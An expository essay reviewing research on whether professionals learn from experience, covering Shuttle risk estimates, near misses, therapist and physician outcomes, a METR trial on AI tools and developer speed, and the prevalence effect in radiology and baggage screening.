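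Engineers and managers had watched the same 24 flights, and neither group had ever seen a Shuttle lost. The better estimates drew on the record of other rockets. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, reviewed the history of solid-fuel rockets, the type used in the Shuttle's boosters, and found that 121 of nearly 2,900 flights had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature designs, and that special care might bring the rate slightly below 1 in 100. Each Shuttle had two boosters, so the risk of a booster failure on each flight was about double the rate for a single rocket.

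Given that history, 24 safe flights should not have changed anyone's estimate of the risk much. Suppose someone had begun with an estimate of 1 loss in 50 flights and given it the weight of 50 actual flights. After 24 successes, the method Winkler and colleagues recommend would have lowered the estimate only to 1 in 74.

NASA officials replied that a record of unmanned rockets did not apply to a vehicle with a crew, for which the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. He also suspected that management might be exaggerating to protect its funding. If so, its figure was not really a judgement, and the figure's inaccuracy is little evidence of how well managers can estimate risk.

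Being an engineer did not guarantee a good estimate either. For the Shuttle's main engines, engineers at the manufacturer put the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000, engineers at NASA's Marshall center at 1 in 300, and an independent consultant at 1 or 2 in 100. Neither of the two Shuttle losses came from the main engines, but 135 flights without such a loss are still consistent with a rate as high as 1 in 45. Thirty years of flying therefore did not show which estimate was right.

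### Feedback on only some decisions

An employer has 100 applicants for 20 jobs, and 70 of the applicants could do the work well. If the employer hires at random, about 14 of the 20 hires will succeed. The employer could easily credit this 70% success rate to being a good judge of people. About 56 of the 80 rejected applicants would also have succeeded, but the employer never finds this out.

Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth analysed this problem in 1978 to explain why people stay confident in poor judgement. The share of hires who succeed depends on the employer's judgement, but also on how many applicants could do the job and how many the employer has to take. Someone who looks only at the successes cannot separate these causes. Luck makes skill even harder to detect. For example, an employer choosing at random will usually make between 12 and 16 good hires, so an employer with some real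 skill, who averages 16, would often do no better in a given year.

The illusion of skill is strongest when failures are rare. If one borrower in 100 defaults, a loan officer who approves every application without reading it will be right 99% of the time. After 10,000 loans, the officer will have about 9,900 successes without any skill in judging borrowers.

Employers could test their judgement by hiring a few rejected applicants and seeing how they did, but nobody would run the equivalent test where a mistake could kill people. NASA, for example, could not launch a Shuttle that its engineers had declared unsafe just to find out whether they were right.

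### Predictions that change the outcome

Sometimes people do learn the outcome, but they have helped to cause it. Einhorn gave the example of a waiter in a busy restaurant who believes he can tell which customers will tip well. He gives them better service, and they tip better. Hogarth's typhoid doctor made the same mistake with worse results, because he helped to cause the illness he predicted.

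Employers also influence their hires, by training and supporting them. If training raised the success rate from 70% to 85%, the employer who had picked at random would see 17 of 20 hires succeed, and might credit their own skill at choosing people.

A prediction more often prevents the outcome when the danger is rare. An engineer warns that a dam is weak, the owners strengthen it, and it does not burst. Nobody can tell from this whether the engineer averted a disaster or raised a false alarm. Colleagues who remember only that nothing happened may take the next warning less seriously, and engineers who are good at spotting weak dams may have records that look no better than those of engineers who worry too much.

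### Choosing after experience, and after reading the odds

Hertwig and colleagues tested how people treat rare outcomes after learning about them in different ways. They asked 100 students at the Technion in Israel to choose between pairs of gambles for real money. Half read the odds. The other half saw two buttons on a screen, each of which drew a random outcome from one of the gambles, and could press them as often as they liked before choosing.

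In one problem, students chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. Of those who read the odds, 36% gambled, compared with 72% of those who learned about the gamble by sampling its outcomes. When the choice was between a certain gain of 3 points and a 10% chance of winning 32, 48% of the readers gambled, compared with 20% of the samplers. In both problems, the samplers chose as if they gave the rare outcome less weight than the readers did. Across six problems, the two groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points.

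Experience sometimes led to better choices. An 80% chance of winning 4 is worth more on average than a certain 3, and 88% of the samplers preferred it, compared with 36% of the readers. The readers seem to have worried too much about the 20% chance of getting nothing. The samplers chose the option with the higher average value more often than the readers did in two of the six problems and less often in the other four. Learning from experience apparently helps when the rare outcome should have little influence on the choice and hurts when it should have a lot.

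Much of the difference came from how little the students saw. They typically drew 15 times per problem, about seven times from each gamble, and 78% met the rare outcome less often than the odds implied. This is normal with small samples. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a gamble with a 10% chance of a prize, they should win twice on average, but about 392 will win less often than that and only 323 more often.

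When the rare outcome was bad, students who happened to see it less often than expected chose the gamble containing it 92% of the time, while those who saw it at least as often as expected chose it 50% of the time. Veterans may well divide in the same way, with a lucky majority who give a danger too little weight and a minority who have lived through it and perhaps give it too much.

### How much is due to small samples?

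Craig Fox and Liat Hadar argued in 2006 that people who learn by sampling underweight rare events only because their small samples contain too few of them, so no new theory of choice is needed. Barron and Ursino (2013), who describe this argument in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, replied that small samples don't fully explain the effect.

The largest body of evidence is mixed. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) pooled 80 datasets in which 4,400 people made about 45,000 choices after sampling the options' outcomes. Their choices differed from those of people who read descriptions of the options by about 10 or 13 percentage points, depending on the measure. The gap was about 20 points when one option was safe, and much smaller or nearly absent when both were risky.

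Small samples were the biggest cause. People who could decide when to stop typically drew 20 times in total, and in 36% of trials they did not see every possible outcome.

However, the gap persisted when researchers reduced or removed this problem, for example by making people draw 100 times. In such experiments it averaged about 15 points, with results from 3.5 to 26. This average is not comparable with the overall one because these studies used their own selection of problems. Some of the methods also changed how people sampled, so Wulff and colleagues looked in their data for people who happened to have seen the outcomes at close to the true frequencies. A gap remained in five of the six problems with enough such cases.

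Researchers have not settled what causes the rest. One possible explanation is that people rely on what they saw last, which is unlikely to include a rare event. In the 2004 experiment, the second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of the final choices and the first half only 59%. But Wulff and colleagues found this pattern only in experiments where people chose when to stop drawing. It may arise because people stop soon after seeing something that persuades them, rather than because they forget earlier draws.

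Evidence is split on another possible explanation, that people give too little weight even to the rare outcomes they have seen. Of the analyses that Wulff and colleagues collected, 12 found that people gave these outcomes too little weight and 14 found that they gave them too much.

These experiments differ greatly from a career. Olschewski et al. (2023) point out in *The Future of Decisions From Experience* that most of them use a simplified choice between two options, with numbers as feedback. Besides seeing their own patients, doctors read statistics and hear about colleagues' patients. The 2004 experiment counted chances of up to 20% as rare, whereas a 1-in-14,000 reaction would be very unlikely to appear in 15 draws.

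The effect of small samples follows from arithmetic, so it should carry over to real careers and be worse for rarer events. Whatever small samples don't explain is a much weaker basis for conclusions about professionals. Hertwig and colleagues suggest that the combined effect may be one reason doctors and parents disagree about vaccines. Parents read that one child in 14,000 has a seizure after vaccination, while their doctor remembers hundreds of children who were fine. Here the doctor's calmer attitude may be the better guide, because the risk is small.

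### Near misses

*Near misses*, events that could well have ended in disaster but by chance did not, give people more cases to learn from. If a field has ten near misses for every disaster, and the chance of a disaster is 1% each year, then the chance of a near miss is 10% each year, and 96% of 30-year careers will include at least one. What people learn from a near miss depends on whether they see it as a warning.

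NASA's managers had plenty of warnings before the Challenger accident, because hot gas had damaged the O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster joints, on several earlier flights. On one flight, it eroded a ring a third of the way through its radius. In tests, a ring failed only when it was cut through a full radius, so officials concluded that they had a safety factor of three.

Feynman considered this a misuse of the term. The rings were not designed to erode, so any erosion showed that something was wrong. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, he argued, the bridge has no safety factor, even though it is still standing. He compared the reliance on earlier flights to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot gives little assurance about the next.

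Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, tested whether people generally treat near misses as successes. Students, NASA employees and NASA contractors read about and rated a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. They rated the near-miss manager about as highly as the successful one, and both well above the one who failed. According to *Management Insights* (2008), a summary in the same journal, they also thought the near-miss manager more deserving of promotion than the one whose identical decisions had ended in failure. The NASA participants made this mistake even though NASA had lost two Shuttles after near misses.

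In a second set of studies, participants who knew about a near miss chose riskier options than those who did not, because the situation felt safer to them. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that people felt less at risk without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. They reached this conclusion after considering a more defensible explanation, that participants took the near miss as a sign that the system might be sturdier than it had seemed.

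A later study by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, quoted in the security writer Bruce Schneier's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015), found that people underestimate future danger when they think of a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. They become more careful when they think of it as a disaster that almost happened.

After a large accident, investigators often find earlier near misses. *Flirting with Disaster*, in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that another American nuclear plant narrowly avoided a similar accident two years before Three Mile Island, and that burst tyres had pierced Concorde's fuel tanks on five flights before the fatal crash of 2000. According to ScienceBlog, foam had struck the orbiter on at least seven launches before the strike that led to the loss of Columbia.

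These lists make the warnings look clearer than they were. Investigators start from the accident and search backwards for its cause, and nobody makes a similar list of oddities that never led to anything. To judge how worrying a foam strike was, NASA would have needed to know how often a strike of that size did serious damage, and the seven earlier launches could not have shown that. The O-rings were a stronger warning, because engineers could see that the seals were not working as designed and did not understand why.

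Collecting near misses also takes deliberate effort. *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*, from BYU News, reports that the management scholar Madsen found NASA recorded near misses better when its leaders stressed safety and the importance of the project. Few people were reporting them when Columbia flew.

Feynman found one group at NASA that could learn from errors without waiting for near misses. The Shuttle's software had a separate team of testers, who acted as the programmers' opponents and tested the finished programs as a suspicious customer would. They regarded any error at this stage as very serious, even though it had endangered nobody, and traced its origin in detail. The programmers therefore got feedback on errors that might have been fatal in flight. By 1986 the testers had found errors at this stage only about six times.

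## Does long practice help where outcomes are slow, missing or unclear?

The Shuttle's programmers learned about their mistakes from a separate team that looked for them. Few clinical psychologists have anyone to tell them when they have misdiagnosed a personality disorder or misjudged whether a patient will be violent. If skill depends on feedback, years of practice should add little to their accuracy in these judgements.

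*The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Spengler, White and colleagues, 2009) combined studies from 1970 to 1996 that covered 4,607 clinicians. Those with more education or clinical experience judged more accurately, but only by 0.12 standard deviations (*d* = 0.12). If accuracy follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen clinician with more education or experience would be more accurate than one with less about 53% of the time. A later analysis of studies from 1997 to 2010, with 6,685 clinicians, found a gap of 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.26), so the benefit is probably real but small.

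These figures mix years of practice with years of education. They also average over many kinds of judgement, so practice could help a good deal with one task without this showing in the average. Clinicians could not easily identify such a task by how sure they feel. *A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making* combined 36 studies in which 1,485 clinicians rated their confidence, and found that confidence was only weakly related to accuracy.

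### Therapists who could see their patients' scores

*Do Psychotherapists Improve With Time and Experience?* (Goldberg, Rousmaniere and colleagues, 2016) followed the same therapists over time instead of comparing veterans with beginners. It used 18 years of records from the counselling centre of a large American university, covering 170 therapists and 6,591 patients. Before every session, each patient filled in a 45-item questionnaire about symptoms, relationships and daily life, and therapists could look at the scores at any time. The centre usually assigned new patients to whichever therapist had a free slot, so experienced therapists had little chance to pick easier cases.

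Patients improved by 0.94 standard deviations on average, about as much as in clinical trials. But the therapists' results got slightly worse with time, by 0.012 standard deviations a year, or roughly one fewer successful treatment per 148 patients. Over ten years that would add up to 0.12, about an eighth of the total benefit, but this is a guess, because half of the therapists had less than 2.6 years of records. The decline remained when the researchers allowed for how ill the patients were, how long treatment lasted, the therapist's age and earlier training, and the size of the caseload.

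Therapists did get better at keeping patients. The odds that a patient would leave after one or two sessions fell by about 2% with each year of experience. The theory predicts some improvement here, because a therapist notices at once when a patient stops coming. But the effect was small, and it was less certain when the researchers measured experience in cases instead of years.

Goldberg and colleagues also report that 67 of the 170 therapists, or 39%, got better results over time. Most of these improvements were probably luck. Half of the therapists had 19 patients or fewer, and if no therapist had changed, about half would still have shown an upward trend. The researchers' main model allows for luck, and its estimate of how much therapists differ implies that about a quarter of them were really improving, most very slowly.

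Germer, Weyrich and colleagues (2022), in *Does practice really make perfect?*, repeated the analysis and found largely no association between therapists' experience and outcomes. FORRT, a database of replications, counts this as a success, although the original analysis found a slight decline. Neither analysis found that therapists improved with experience.

### Why the scores may have taught so little

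The centre's therapists had prompt feedback, one of the two conditions for skilled intuition, but still didn't improve. One likely reason is that patients vary too much for one therapist to learn from the scores which methods work. Suppose a new method raises the average improvement by 0.2, about a fifth of the whole benefit of therapy. Individual patients' improvement has a standard deviation of 1.1. A therapist would need to treat about 475 patients with the old method and 475 with the new one to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the usual statistical test. The average therapist in the study saw 39 patients in total.

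A score can still help the patient who produced it, because it may show that the patient is getting worse while there is time to act, even if the therapist learns nothing to use with the next patient. Comparing patients whose therapists did and didn't see the scores would therefore not be enough to show that feedback builds skill. A trial would also have to show that the therapists kept improving from year to year, or kept their advantage after the scores stopped.

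A separate 2016 study by Goldberg, Babins-Wagner and colleagues suggests that therapists can improve with experience when they have a clearer system of informative feedback. The study was not a randomised trial, so other differences between the workplaces could also explain the improvement.

Goldberg and colleagues think that the kind of experience may matter more than the amount. They suggest that therapists rehearse difficult conversations, practise with actors who play patients, and set themselves small goals for patients whose scores are poor. These exercises are more like a musician's practice than a normal working day. They also avoid part of the statistical problem, since a supervisor can comment on one rehearsed conversation without waiting for hundreds of outcomes. But those comments are useful only if the supervisor knows what helps patients.

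### Does psychotherapy have experts?

Tracey, Wampold, Lichtenberg and Goodyear argued in 2014 that therapists in ordinary practice typically lack the conditions for improvement. The Society of Clinical Psychology's *Do psychotherapists improve with time and experience?*, a summary of the Goldberg study, repeats their point that therapists may not have the feedback they need to assess their decisions. Wampold also worked on the Goldberg study, so the two sources are not independent.

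In a 20-year survey of more than 4,000 therapists in several countries, Orlinsky and Rønnestad found that most felt they were developing professionally. Those with 15 or more years in practice were more likely than less experienced therapists to feel their work was effective. A meta-analysis by Stein and Lambert (1995) linked experience to modestly better outcomes and fewer dropouts, but it compared different groups of therapists at one point in time. More recent comparisons of that kind have generally found that experienced therapists do not get better outcomes.

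Much of the disagreement is about what counts as expertise. Hill and colleagues (2015) followed 23 trainees, who became better at using helping skills and formed better relationships with their patients, but their patients' symptoms did not improve any faster. The study is evidence of growing expertise if expertise means doing what good therapists do, but not if it means helping patients recover.

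If expertise means measurably better results, the sceptics have the stronger case. Therapists' sense of their own progress is weak evidence, because they tend to overestimate their effectiveness and miss patients who are getting worse. Differences between therapists were also small in the Goldberg study, accounting for only about 1% of the variation in how much patients improved. By that estimate, a therapist better than five in six colleagues would produce an improvement of about 1.05, compared with 0.94 for an average therapist.

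The evidence doesn't show that therapists have no skill. On average, the centre's therapists had started graduate school about five years before their first recorded patient, so they might already have learned most of what they ever would. Goldberg and colleagues tested this and found that therapists' earlier experience made no difference to how their results changed over time, but nearly all the therapists had some training. Orlinsky and Rønnestad's study also included more therapists with long careers in private practice, who may have developed differently.

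### Doctors who know less than their juniors

In medicine, unlike psychotherapy, researchers can often check a doctor's decisions against an agreed standard. Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai (2005), in *The Relationship between Clinical Experience and Quality of Health Care*, reviewed 62 evaluations that related doctors' age or years in practice to their performance. More experienced doctors did worse on every outcome in 32 evaluations (52%). They did worse on some outcomes and no differently on the rest in another 13, and better on every outcome in one.

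| What the researchers measured | Evaluations | Experienced doctors worse on some or all outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 12 | 12 |
| Following standards for diagnosis, screening and prevention | 24 | 15 |
| Following standards for treatment | 19 | 14 |
| What happened to patients | 7 | 4 |

The result was most consistent for knowledge. In a survey about heart attacks, for example, doctors under 40 were more likely than older ones to believe in treatments that trials had shown to save lives, such as aspirin, and less likely to believe in preventive use of the drug lidocaine, which trials had discredited.

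There is less evidence on patient outcomes. In the study that Choudhry and colleagues consider the strongest, 4,546 doctors treated 39,007 patients with heart attacks, and mortality was 0.5% higher for each year since the doctor had left medical school. That estimate is less than twice its standard error, so much of it could be due to chance. Most of the original researchers were not studying experience and included the doctor's age only as one of many characteristics.

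These studies also provide little evidence about unusual patients, because researchers can check whether a doctor follows a standard only if one exists, and standards exist mainly for common conditions that many trials have covered. A doctor who has forgotten a screening guideline may still be the best at recognising a disease it does not cover. Choudhry and colleagues acknowledge that older doctors may have better judgement in complex cases or be better diagnosticians, and that nobody had rigorously tested this.

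### Old training or missing feedback?

Missing feedback could explain why doctors fail to improve, but not why older doctors know less than younger ones. Older doctors must have forgotten things, or medicine must have changed after they qualified. Choudhry and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that doctors acquire their "toolkits" in training and do not update them regularly. The lidocaine example fits this well, because older doctors had learned something that later turned out to be wrong. Outdated training probably explains most of the gap, and poor feedback may explain why doctors do not notice and close it.

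The size of each effect is harder to estimate. Goldberg and colleagues followed the same therapists over time, which removes the differences between generations, and found that the remaining decline was tiny. This suggests that practice itself does little harm, but knowledge about drugs and operations may go out of date faster than knowledge about therapy.

Choudhry and colleagues also suggested that the gap might narrow as doctors who had trained in evidence-based medicine grew older. *Physicians' clinical experience and its association with healthcare quality (2021)* covers 63 evaluations published between 2004 and 2020. Experience was associated with better care, at least in part, in 27 evaluations (43%), with no difference in 22 (35%) and with worse care in 14 (22%). In the older review, 73% of evaluations were wholly or partly negative. Such a change would be expected if the earlier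 decline had come largely from outdated training. However, the two reviews covered different mixes of outcomes, and the positive results in the later one came mainly from measures of safety, especially in surgery, so the change could reflect what researchers chose to measure.

Outside surgery, a small disadvantage remains. In *Physician age and outcomes in elderly patients in hospital in the US*, Tsugawa, Newhouse and colleagues (2017) examined about 737,000 admissions of patients aged 65 or over. The doctors worked scheduled shifts, so patients did not choose them. Within 30 days, 10.8% of patients whose doctors were under 40 had died, compared with 11.1% of those whose doctors were in their forties. The difference is about one death in 330 patients, too small for any doctor to detect from their own cases.

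### Where doctors quickly see what went wrong

Surgeons get better feedback than most doctors because they see bleeding during the operation and many complications within days. A review reported in Becker's Hospital Review's *Surgeons get better with experience, study shows* found that surgeons improve with years of practice and with the number of operations they have done. The improvement levels off, and in three of the studies performance fell again late in the surgeon's career. The improvement is also specific to each procedure, so hundreds of routine operations may do little to prepare a surgeon for a rare one.

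*Physician Age and Patient Outcomes* (Heybati, Jacox and colleagues, 2026) compared surgery with non-surgical care across 17 studies and more than seven million patients. Older surgeons generally had lower patient mortality than younger ones, but in non-surgical care, younger doctors had lower patient mortality. The theory of feedback predicts this contrast, but it is not firm evidence because only three studies covered non-surgical care, the researchers rated none of the 17 as having a low risk of bias, and differences in deaths from the operation itself were inconsistent. Among the older studies in Choudhry and colleagues' review, more years in practice was associated with higher mortality after heart bypass surgery.

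The number of cases a doctor has handled may be a better measure of experience than age. *Association of mortality and physician experience in prehospital anaesthesia*, published in 2025, covers doctors new to Finland's emergency helicopters, who sometimes have to anaesthetise badly injured or ill patients before they reach hospital. Among 1,638 patients, 38% died within 30 days when the doctor was in the group with the fewest such cases, and 26% when the doctor was in the group with the most. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the odds of death were still 41% lower in the most experienced group, with a confidence interval from 6% to 62% lower. The doctors may have improved with practice, but weaker ones may also have left before handling many cases.

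Learning from practice may also end quite early. PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, summarises a study in which emergency doctors with more than a year and a half of experience were less likely to make an error, while age made no difference. If most of the benefit comes that early, a doctor with 30 years of practice may have little advantage over one with five.

### Developers who thought they were faster

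People can also misjudge work whose results they see every day. A software developer knows whether a program works and roughly how long it took to write, but not how long the same job would have taken with different tools.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a randomised trial that supplied the missing comparison. They paid 16 experienced developers to do 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, in large software projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. Before each task, the developer forecast how long it would take with and without AI tools. The researchers then decided at random whether the developer could use AI. Afterwards, they asked the developers how much AI had changed the time they needed. They also paid economists and machine-learning specialists to predict the result,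 paying more for better predictions.

| Estimate | Effect of AI tools on time per task |
|---|---|
| Developers, before the work | 24% shorter |
| Developers, after the work | 20% shorter |
| 34 economics experts | 39% shorter |
| 54 machine-learning experts | 38% shorter |
| Measured result | 19% longer |

A job that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it, but the developers believed it had taken about 80. The confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, so its size is uncertain, but even a 2% slowdown is far from the 20% time saving they perceived.

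The developers had some general skill at judging time. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. They had done many such tasks and seen how long they took, but they had never seen the same task done both with and without AI. The trial didn't show them this either, because each task was done only one way. Some said working with AI took less effort, which may have felt like working faster.

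METR (2025), the research group that ran the trial, thought "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" was a much more robust lesson than "AI slows down developers". Years on a project, followed by many hours with the tools, did not prevent the misjudgement. But the trial had no novices, so it cannot show whether experience made the misjudgement better or worse.

The measured slowdown applies to tools from the first half of 2025 and to large projects that the developers already knew very well, so it is not a guide to what AI tools do now. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) collected data from 57 developers on more than 800 tasks. The ten who had also taken part in the first trial were now 18% faster with AI (confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower). The new recruits were 4% faster (from 15% faster to 9% slower).

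METR considers these new figures unreliable and thinks the true gain is probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those in the study said they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off. Like an employer who never sees how rejected applicants would have done, a developer who always uses AI never sees how the work would have gone without it.

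Asking people directly is an imperfect substitute. METR (2026) surveyed people about AI and productivity in the spring and warned that respondents struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. Some developers in the follow-up reported very large gains. They may well be right, but the developers in the first trial felt faster when they were slower.

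## Do experienced observers catch things that almost never appear?

Radiologists who screen healthy women for breast cancer know what it looks like but almost never find it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts the rate in North America at three or four cancers per 1,000 women screened. A radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year would therefore see 15 to 20 cancers, far more examples than most people get of a rare event. It may be harder to keep finding cancers among almost 5,000 normal mammograms than to learn what they look like.

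Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed in 2005 that rarity alone makes people miss a larger share of targets. Psychologists call this the *prevalence effect*, prevalence being the share of cases that contain a target. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, a 2025 paper on remedies, people missed 7% of targets when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Later experiments found the effect in searches for weapons in baggage, hazards on the road and cancers in medical images. It occurs even when people can look at each picture for as long as they like.

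### A stricter threshold and a shorter search

Psychologists usually explain the effect with *signal detection theory*. Every picture gives the observer some evidence that a target is there. Pictures with a target usually give more, but not always, because some harmless shadows look like tumours and some tumours look like harmless tissue. *Sensitivity*, or d′, is the distance between the average evidence from the two kinds of picture, in standard deviations. It measures how well the observer can tell them apart, and an observer with a d′ of zero is guessing. The *criterion*, or c, is how much evidence the observer needs before saying "present". A stricter criterion leads to more misses but fewer false alarms, in which the observer reports a target that isn't there.

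When targets become rare, people require more evidence before reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that this criterion rose by 1.8 standard deviations when targets were rare, while sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from non-targets, did not reliably change. The direction of the shift is hardly in doubt, but its true size may be smaller, because small studies reported the largest effects and the researchers could get usable data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons.

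A stricter criterion is often sensible. Suppose a certain shadow is ten times as common on films with cancer as on films without. If half of all films show cancer, a film with this shadow has a 91% chance of showing it. If only 1% do, the chance is 9%, and "no cancer" is usually the right answer. In the standard model, with c measured from the point halfway between the two averages, the criterion that produces the fewest errors is

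c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

where p is the prevalence. For an observer with a d′ of 2, this is 0 at 50% prevalence and 2.3 at 1%.

The formula gives equal weight to a miss and a false alarm, but in cancer screening a miss is worse. If a missed cancer were 99 times as bad as an unnecessary recall, the best criterion at 1% prevalence would be 0 again. If observers are making a mistake, it is that they adjust their criterion for rarity without giving enough weight to the harm of a miss.

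People also stop searching sooner as targets become rarer. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a 2019 review, reports that they look at fewer of the objects in each picture and answer "absent" more quickly.

### The same films in a clinic and in a test

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested whether this happens to specialists at work. Fourteen radiologists at a large teaching hospital, with 5 to 30 years of experience, agreed to take part. Over nine months the researchers slipped 100 mammograms into their normal workload, 50 with cancer and 50 without. This raised the prevalence of cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and nobody reported noticing an inserted case. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 films in a test session of about three hours, knowing it was a study.

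| | Clinic (about 1% had cancer) | Test session (50% had cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| False alarms on clear films | 20% | 27% |

The difference in false alarms could be due to chance, but the difference in misses is very unlikely to be. The radiologists in the clinic missed 15 cancers. In the test session, all six readers found the same seven of these, and each of the other eight was found by at least one reader, so all 15 had visible signs.

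The clinic and the test session differed in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues could not compare high and low prevalence in the same setting, because radiologists would have noticed if half of their patients had cancer, and a laboratory version at 1% would have needed thousands of normal films. They argue that motivation cannot explain the gap, since people should try harder with what they take to be real patients. That is reasonable, but fatigue, interruptions and the workload of a normal day could still account for part of it.

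The figures also don't fit a pure change of criterion very well. If the radiologists had kept their sensitivity from the test session and only become strict enough to miss 30% of cancers, they should have raised false alarms on about 10% of the clear films, but they did so on 20%. Shorter searches fit the figures better. If the radiologists had left a fifth of the suspicious spots unexamined, detections would have fallen from 88% to 70% and false alarms from 27% to about 22%. With 50 films of each kind, the study is too small to settle this.

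In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, the researchers estimate that about half of the cancers missed in screening may be missed because cancer is rare. They think people have little voluntary control over this, so radiologists can't overcome it by reminding themselves how important the task is.

If the error rates in the table held at the usual prevalence of 0.3%, reading as the radiologists did in the test session would produce about 130 more false alarms for each additional cancer found. The true figure is uncertain because the researchers chose the films for the study and the difference in false alarms may be partly due to chance.

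### Does more experience reduce the effect?

Experience makes people better at seeing what is on a film. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, a 2025 study from Singapore, consultant radiologists working without AI found 68.5% of cancers, compared with 56.9% for junior residents and 55.4% for senior residents. All three groups had similarly low false alarm rates. But the accuracy figures imply that half of the films showed cancer, so the study can't show whether consultants would still find more cancers in a clinic where very few films show it.

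In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) showed 21 professionals, mostly medical technologists, and 25 novices images of white blood cells for two seconds each. They asked whether each cell was a blast, which is often a sign of leukaemia. Half of the cells were blasts at first, and then 20%. The professionals were right about 80% of the time and the novices 68%. When the computer told them after every answer whether they were right, both groups became stricter about calling a cell a blast once blasts were rarer. Without this feedback, neither group changed much.

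The professionals shifted less than the novices did, but this isn't clear evidence that experience gives protection. The formula above predicts a smaller shift for anyone with higher sensitivity, because the base rate matters less when the evidence is clearer. The number of cells a professional saw at work made no clear difference. The nine who reviewed more than 1,000 blood samples a year and the nine who reviewed fewer than 500 both became stricter. These groups are small, and a 20% prevalence is not very rare. Caruso and colleagues, with many more studies, found no reliable difference between professionals and novices in the size of the shift.

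Kahneman and Klein consider quick, clear feedback essential for learning a skill, but in the pooled studies, feedback after every answer increased the shift toward answering "absent" by about one standard deviation. A person who hears "correct" after almost every "absent" learns that "absent" is the safe answer. Radiologists rarely get such feedback, so laboratory experiments that provide it may exaggerate the effect in clinics. The mammographers in the 2013 study still missed more cancers at work, probably because they already knew how rare cancer is.

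Jeremy Wolfe co-wrote much of the work on professionals, so contrary results from other groups are valuable. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* (2013), neither radiologists nor novices missed a larger share of lesions when lesions were rare. This may be because the search was fairly easy, and people still notice an obvious target when they use a stricter criterion or search for slightly less time.

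Less experienced airport screeners show a similar effect. Wolfe and colleagues gave airport officers who had recently finished training five sets of X-rayed bags to search for guns, knives and bombs. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that weapons were rare in every set except the fourth. The officers did better on the fourth set, and some of the improvement carried over to the fifth. Training had not removed the effect of rarity for these officers, but the experiment did not test any with twenty years of service.

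Real searches usually involve many kinds of target, some much rarer than others. In *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* (2014), Stephen Mitroff and Adam Biggs analysed millions of searches from *Airport Scanner*, a phone game in which players look for forbidden items in luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of bags, but only 27% of those in fewer than 0.15%. The players were not professional screeners, and some of the rarest items may have been harder to recognise.

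The same problem could affect specialists, because a particular sign of a disease is often much rarer than the disease. One sign of breast cancer, distorted tissue structure, appears in fewer than 0.05% of mammograms, so a radiologist who reads 5,000 a year would see it at most two or three times.

### Things nobody was looking for

Screeners who miss a gun are looking for guns, but people can also miss something conspicuous because their attention is on something else, which psychologists call *inattentional blindness*. In 2013, Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe tested this by asking 24 radiologists to search five sets of lung scans for nodules, small growths that may be cancer. In the last set, the researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule.

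Twenty of the 24 radiologists did not notice the gorilla, though eye tracking showed that most of these had looked straight at it. *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* (2023) points out that none of the untrained viewers, a group of about the same size, noticed it in the same task. If training made no difference, the four people who noticed would all be radiologists about one time in 20, so experience may have helped slightly. It helped far more with finding the nodules.

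Results from other fields are mixed. Skilled basketball players are more likely than novices to spot a person in a gorilla suit walking through a game. However, *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* reports that fingerprint analysts were more likely than novices to miss a large gorilla hidden in a print. Its explanation is that experts have learned to ignore whatever doesn't help them match prints, which is usually an advantage.

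*Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a 2024 review, found five studies of whether radiologists notice unexpected objects, including some that mattered to the patient. In one, Lauren Williams and colleagues (2021) asked 50 radiologists to check scans for lung nodules. The last scan also showed a breast tumour about nine centimetres across, and 66% of the radiologists missed it. Years of experience did not predict who missed it. When the researchers asked another 30 radiologists to look for a wider range of problems, only 3% missed the tumour.

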